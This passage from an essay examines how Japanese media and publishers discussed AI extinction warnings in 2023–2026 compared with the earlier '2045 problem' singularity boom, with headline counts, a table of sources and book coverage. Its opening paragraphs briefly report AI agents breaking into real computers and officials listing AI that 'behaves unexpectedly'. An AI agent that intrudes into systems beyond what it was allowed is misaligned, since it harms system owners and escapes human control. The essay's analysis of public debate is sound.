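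The events of the autumn may have had a small effect on official wording. In July, the draft plan described the danger from high-performance AI mainly as misuse by criminals and terrorists, though it also mentioned failures that spread between systems. By the end of October, officials were listing AI that "behaves unexpectedly" alongside misuse and speaking of danger to people's lives. The break-ins by AI agents happened in between, and they fit the new wording better than Coxon's prediction does. Officials could have added the phrase for other reasons, such as bringing Japanese law closer to European and Californian law.

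For most of the period, though, Japan's AI policy and the extinction warnings addressed different concerns. Officials were focused on a shrinking workforce and a widening gap with other countries, while the signers of the extinction statement worried about what a future system might do to everyone. Hardly anything in the officials' plans depended on whether the warnings were true, so they could carry on without rejecting them. Keeping policy separate from the warnings became harder once AI agents began to break into real computers. The government could then treat loss of control as a security problem, which ministries know how to handle, and prepare a law against it without taking a position on extinction.

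## Did the warnings revive the 2045 problem or displace it?

The extinction warnings do not seem to have revived the "2045 problem" in Japan. In autumn 2026, Japanese headlines about extinction did not mention 2045 or the singularity, and most referred simply to "AI". But the new coverage relied on an idea central to the singularity, that AI will speed up its own improvement. The old fear of mass unemployment was also still strong, and Ray Kurzweil kept the year 2045 in a new book, published in Japanese in 2024.

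### What revival and displacement would look like

If the warnings had revived the 2045 problem, new articles and books would mention the year again and return to the themes of the 2010s, such as jobs, longer lives and merging with machines. If they had displaced it, writers would discuss AGI or superintelligence, give dates around 2027 to 2030, and worry more about losing control of AI than about losing work. The word "singularity" may also have survived with a new date and meaning.

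The date is a less useful clue than it seems because the 2045 forecast always included an earlier milestone. Matsuda reported in the abstract of his 2014 conference paper that Kurzweil expected AI to become conscious around 2029 and computers to surpass humankind around 2045. Kurzweil gives a similar timetable in his new book, *The Singularity is Nearer*. He predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and that by 2045 people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI and make themselves a million times more intelligent.

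A journalist who writes that AGI will arrive by 2030 agrees with Kurzweil, at least about when AGI will arrive. The article is evidence of displacement only if the journalist treats human-level AI as the main event rather than a stage on the way to 2045.

The Japanese label made this harder to see. Matsuda's subtitle describes 2045 as the day when computers surpass *jinrui* (人類), humankind, by which he meant all people combined. Readers can easily mistake this for the day when a computer first outdoes a single person, which Kurzweil expects about fifteen years earlier. Someone who made that mistake could take a forecast of AGI by 2030 to mean that the singularity had moved much closer, although Kurzweil had hardly changed his mind.

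The best test would be to count how often the relevant terms are used. Google Trends could compare Japanese searches for 2045年問題 (2045 problem), シンギュラリティ (singularity), AGI and 超知能 (superintelligence) over the past fifteen years. The National Diet Library's catalogue could show how many books each year had one of these terms in the title, and the newspapers' own databases could do the same for articles. The counts would need some care, because "AGI" is also an abbreviation for other things and a book about the singularity can easily have only "AI" in its title.

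Kawashima's newspaper count is the closest known thing to such a test, but it ends too early to help. Individual books and articles can show that people still used a term, but showing how many did would require better counts.

According to Kawashima's figures, newspaper interest in AI had begun to fade years before the pause letter. If interest in 2045 faded with it, the warnings may have had little left to displace.

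### Kurzweil's sequel in Japanese

NHK's publishing arm released the Japanese edition of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* in November 2024, in Noriaki Takahashi's translation. The National Diet Library catalogues it as シンギュラリティはより近く, a literal translation of the English title, with a subtitle meaning "When Humanity Merges with AI". The same publisher had put シンギュラリティ ("singularity") in the title of a shortened edition of his earlier book in 2016, during the boom, and in 2024 it evidently still thought the word would sell books.

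The publisher's description is as hopeful as anything from the 2010s. It praises Kurzweil for getting all his predictions right, which is an exaggeration, and says people will soon go beyond their biological limits. One of the eight chapters is on the future of work ("good or bad?"), another covers health and happiness over the next thirty years, and the seventh, "Dangers", discusses nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, nanotechnology and AI that people cannot control. Extinction gets part of one chapter in a long book about progress, a little more than the few lines Matsuda gave it at the end of his paper.

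Kurzweil's remedy is for people to keep up with AI by merging with it, but his own dates are a problem. If AI passes human intelligence by 2030 and people cannot connect their brains to it until as late as 2045, they could spend up to fifteen years beside machines far cleverer than they are. Stuart Russell's argument is about this situation. Merging would help only if the machines behaved well, or stayed under control, until people could merge with them.

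There is little evidence of how Japanese readers received the book. Yutaka Matsuo reviewed it for Nikkei, apparently in early 2025, according to *Book Review "Singularity is Closer" by Ray Kurzweil*, a notice from his laboratory at the University of Tokyo. Matsuo, the country's most influential AI adviser, had tried to steer a public discussion away from the singularity less than a year before. The laboratory did not summarise the review, so we cannot assume that he endorsed the book.

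At least ten prefectural libraries, from Hokkaido to Aichi, also hold a copy. Libraries buy many books by famous authors, and no sales figure is known. The Japanese edition shows that the 2045 forecast was still in print and that important people still took notice of it, but not that the 2023 warnings had anything to do with this, since Kurzweil had been making the forecast for almost twenty years.

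### Where the label went

Twelve of the Japanese headlines quoted above, from September to early December 2026, are about the danger of extinction or the calls for a slowdown that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. None of them contains 2045 or シンギュラリティ. The newer terms had not clearly replaced the old label either. Four headlines contain "superintelligence" or "AGI", one of them only because it includes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and in the other eight the only term is "AI".

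Twelve headlines are too few to prove much, and the articles may mention the singularity. Headline writers also have little space, and everybody knows what "AI" is. Kodansha's staff apparently doubted that everyone knew "AGI", since they added the full Japanese term in brackets when they named the autumn e-book sale that softantenna listed. In the same name, they promised readers a look at what comes after "the AI boom".

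The extinction argument also has its own name. In the title of an October essay, yomoyomo called it *AI hametsuron* (AI破滅論), roughly "AI doom theory". Unlike "2045 problem", this name doesn't include a year. A new "year problem" would be awkward because Japanese writers already use "2030 problem" for an ageing population and a shortage of workers.

Recent articles that still use the label "2045 problem" are hard to find. One candidate is *シンギュラリティ(技術的特異点)とは?*, an explainer on a website about connected devices. Its unnamed author defines the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and says it is attracting attention as "the so-called 2045 problem". But the page is undated, and its examples of AI in the news are victories at shogi and go, so it may well predate ChatGPT.

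The word "singularity" has stayed in use longer than the date 2045. At the Japan Economic Foundation's roundtable in April 2024, both the moderator and Akiko Murakami of the AI Safety Institute used it without mentioning the year. A writer for Todaii News, a site for people learning Japanese, discussed Elon Musk's remark that 2026 was "the year of the singularity". The writer treated this as more than a prediction, and said that AI was already taking over the writing of poems, novels, dissertations, advertisements and policy papers.

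Musk's singularity is very different from Kurzweil's, which would be impossible to miss. In 2026 people still went to work and had no computers in their heads, so Musk seems to mean the start of a period of rapid change. Todaii News names an old harm, the replacement of human skills. The site is for language students, so it is weak evidence of what most Japanese people read, but it does show that a writer in Japanese could use the word "singularity" with a new date.

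People also discussed the fear of losing jobs without using the label. In June 2026, three months before Coxon resigned, the business magazine Toyo Keizai ran a series called "Mass AI unemployment is coming" (AI大失業が来る). In that series, Hiroaki Sakuma's *AIはすごすぎて脅威なのか､それとも欠陥があるから問題か？* ("Is AI a threat because it is too good, or a problem because it is flawed?", 2026) uses three recent books to examine how people talk about AI. Its introduction mentions unemployment and corporate layoffs first, and then the worry that AI will eventually surpass human beings.

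Sakuma's question helps sort these fears. The 2045 problem and the extinction warnings belong on the "too good" side, as does mass unemployment, which requires AI to be good at people's work. Biased answers and invented facts belong on the other side. A reader who thinks AI is mostly hype can dismiss the first three fears together, while one who has watched it take over a colleague's job may find each easier to believe.

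The idea of machines that speed up science, which Tsukamoto thought most people had missed in 2014, also came back. In autumn 2026, TV Asahi's New York bureau chief and Kodansha's "Intelligence Explosion" both relied on it, but explained it without using the year 2045.

The extinction warnings were probably not the main reason Japanese writers took up the term "AGI". OpenAI had named AGI as its goal years before it released ChatGPT, and Masayoshi Son used the term to promote SoftBank's plans, not to warn anyone. The companies' success would have spread their vocabulary even if nobody had signed the extinction statement.

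### Eleven books and articles compared

The table shows the dates, harms and remedies in eleven Japanese or translated items. A dash means that no date or remedy is known.

| Source | Date named | Harm named | Remedy offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiji's report on Hinton, May 2023 | — | Lost jobs, fakes, misuse | No further expansion until scientists can control AI |
| Hiroshi Yamakawa's essay, 2024 | "Soon", no year | Loss of control, threat to human survival | People and AI adjust to each other as equals |
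| Kurzweil, Japanese edition, November 2024 | End of the 2020s; 2045 | Lost jobs, several kinds of catastrophe | Merge with AI |
| Todaii News, undated | 2026 | Replacement of human skills | — |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, Japanese edition, April 2026 | — | Extinction | A treaty to stop the race |
| Sakuma, June 2026 | — | Lost jobs, AI surpassing people | Think critically about how people describe AI |
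| Kodansha's first promotion, 10 September 2026 | — | Denies extinction | Redesign civilisation |
| Akahata, 11 September 2026 | End of the 2020s | Extinction | A temporary ban on development |
| TV Asahi, 15 September 2026 | Within a year | Loss of control | Slow down |
| Kodansha's second promotion, 24 October 2026 | The next ten years | Extinction | Learn about AGI |
| Mizutani, 3 December 2026 | — | Extinction | Read and think calmly |

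This sample is small and far from random. Most of the items were chosen because they discuss the danger of extinction, so nothing can be concluded from extinction being the most common harm. A search for "2045" would have produced a different table. The dates and remedies are more informative because the items weren't chosen for them.

Only Kurzweil names 2045. Todaii News, Akahata and TV Asahi all give dates before 2030, as we would expect if the warnings had displaced the 2045 problem, but the dates are for different events. Musk's date is for the singularity, Coxon's is for the death of everyone, and Dario Amodei's is for an AI that could take over the internet. More than half the items give no year, which is the clearest difference from the 2010s, when the problem was named after a year.

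The second Kodansha promotion combines the danger in the extinction statement with a deadline, as in the 2045 problem. The editor begins with a warning at the United Nations Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that the most advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. The promotion also refers to a decisive decade, which gives readers a much nearer deadline than 2045.

Hinton, Yudkowsky and Soares, Coxon and Amodei all want people to stop or slow the development of AI, and all of them work in North America or did so until recently. Most of the Japanese writers have other aims. Yamakawa plans for coexistence, Kodansha's September promotion is for a book on redesigning civilisation, and Mizutani and Sakuma want to help readers think. The exception is TV Asahi's bureau chief, who has openly supported Amodei's call to slow development.

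These Japanese remedies are closer to those of the 2045 boom than to what Coxon or Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. In 2015 the communications ministry's study group also wanted society to adapt to AI rather than hold it back. The book in Kodansha's September promotion includes a strategy for Japan, which was one of Matsuda's favourite subjects. So the feared harm seems to have changed more than the response to it.

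The choice of sources may explain part of this pattern. A publisher's promotion will recommend reading a book, and Mizutani was writing for a book site. A table of newspaper editorials or Diet speeches might contain more demands for action.

Kodansha's June page for Toru Nishigaki's new book suggests another reason why writers stopped focusing on 2045. The only year it mentions is 2022, when generative AI caught the world's attention, and it says there is now no going back. Once readers were using AI every day, its current effects on them were a more pressing subject than a prediction about the distant future.

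### Did the earlier boom help the warnings or hurt them?

The 2045 boom may have prepared Japanese readers for the extinction warnings. NHK had shown millions of people a world with superhuman AI, and readers already had a word for it. This familiarity might have made up for gaps in later coverage. For example, Jiji's report on Hinton left out his remark that AI was starting to outdo human intelligence, but a reader who remembered the 2045 problem could have supplied that idea.

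The boom made people familiar with the claim that machines could surpass humans, but popular accounts rarely explained why such machines would resist their owners or why their makers might fail to correct them. A reader who knows only that machines could surpass humans is likely to think of lost jobs, as most people did in 2015.

The opposite view is that the boom taught people to dismiss such claims. Kodansha's editor wrote for people who dismissed the idea of extinction, and Mizutani had once dismissed it himself, but neither blames the 2045 problem. Mizutani compared the idea to conspiracy theories, not to an earlier forecast that had disappointed him.

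People usually learn to ignore alarms after several false ones, but 2045 has not come yet, so its prediction can't be called a false alarm. The boom's forecasts about jobs are a better candidate. They warned of mass unemployment, but in 2026 Japan was short of workers, so anyone who remembered them had some reason to be sceptical of the next forecast. They would still be a poor reason to dismiss warnings of extinction, because how quickly companies replace staff depends on wages, laws and habits as well as on what AI can do.

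In 1973 the writer Ben Goto published a bestseller about the prophecies of Nostradamus, which led many people in Japan to expect the world to end in 1999. The habit of laughing at predictions of humanity's downfall is thus a generation older than the 2045 problem, and ASCII.jp's jokes about Yudkowsky and Soares's book continue it.

The 2045 boom may have done more to encourage dismissal of the warnings by giving people arguments against them. Before the warnings arrived, Nishigaki had already argued against the idea that machines could surpass people, and Eisaku Ide made a similar argument in the Asahi in 2026. Amari and Kurihara also drew on work they had begun long before 2023.

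Neither view explains why extinction talk spread in September 2026. The boom was over by May 2023, when Hinton left Google and the extinction statement came out, but people's memories of it were fresher then. If the boom had prepared people well for the warnings, they should have responded at least as strongly in 2023 as in 2026. If it had made them dismissive, that attitude should have faded slowly, and a post by a little-known researcher would have been unlikely to overcome it. The difference by 2026 was in AI itself and the news about it.

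Pollsters could test both views by asking people whether they had heard of the 2045 problem before 2023, and then how likely they think extinction is. They would have to control for age and education, because someone who was twelve when *NEXT WORLD* was broadcast may remember it differently from someone who was already worried about a job.
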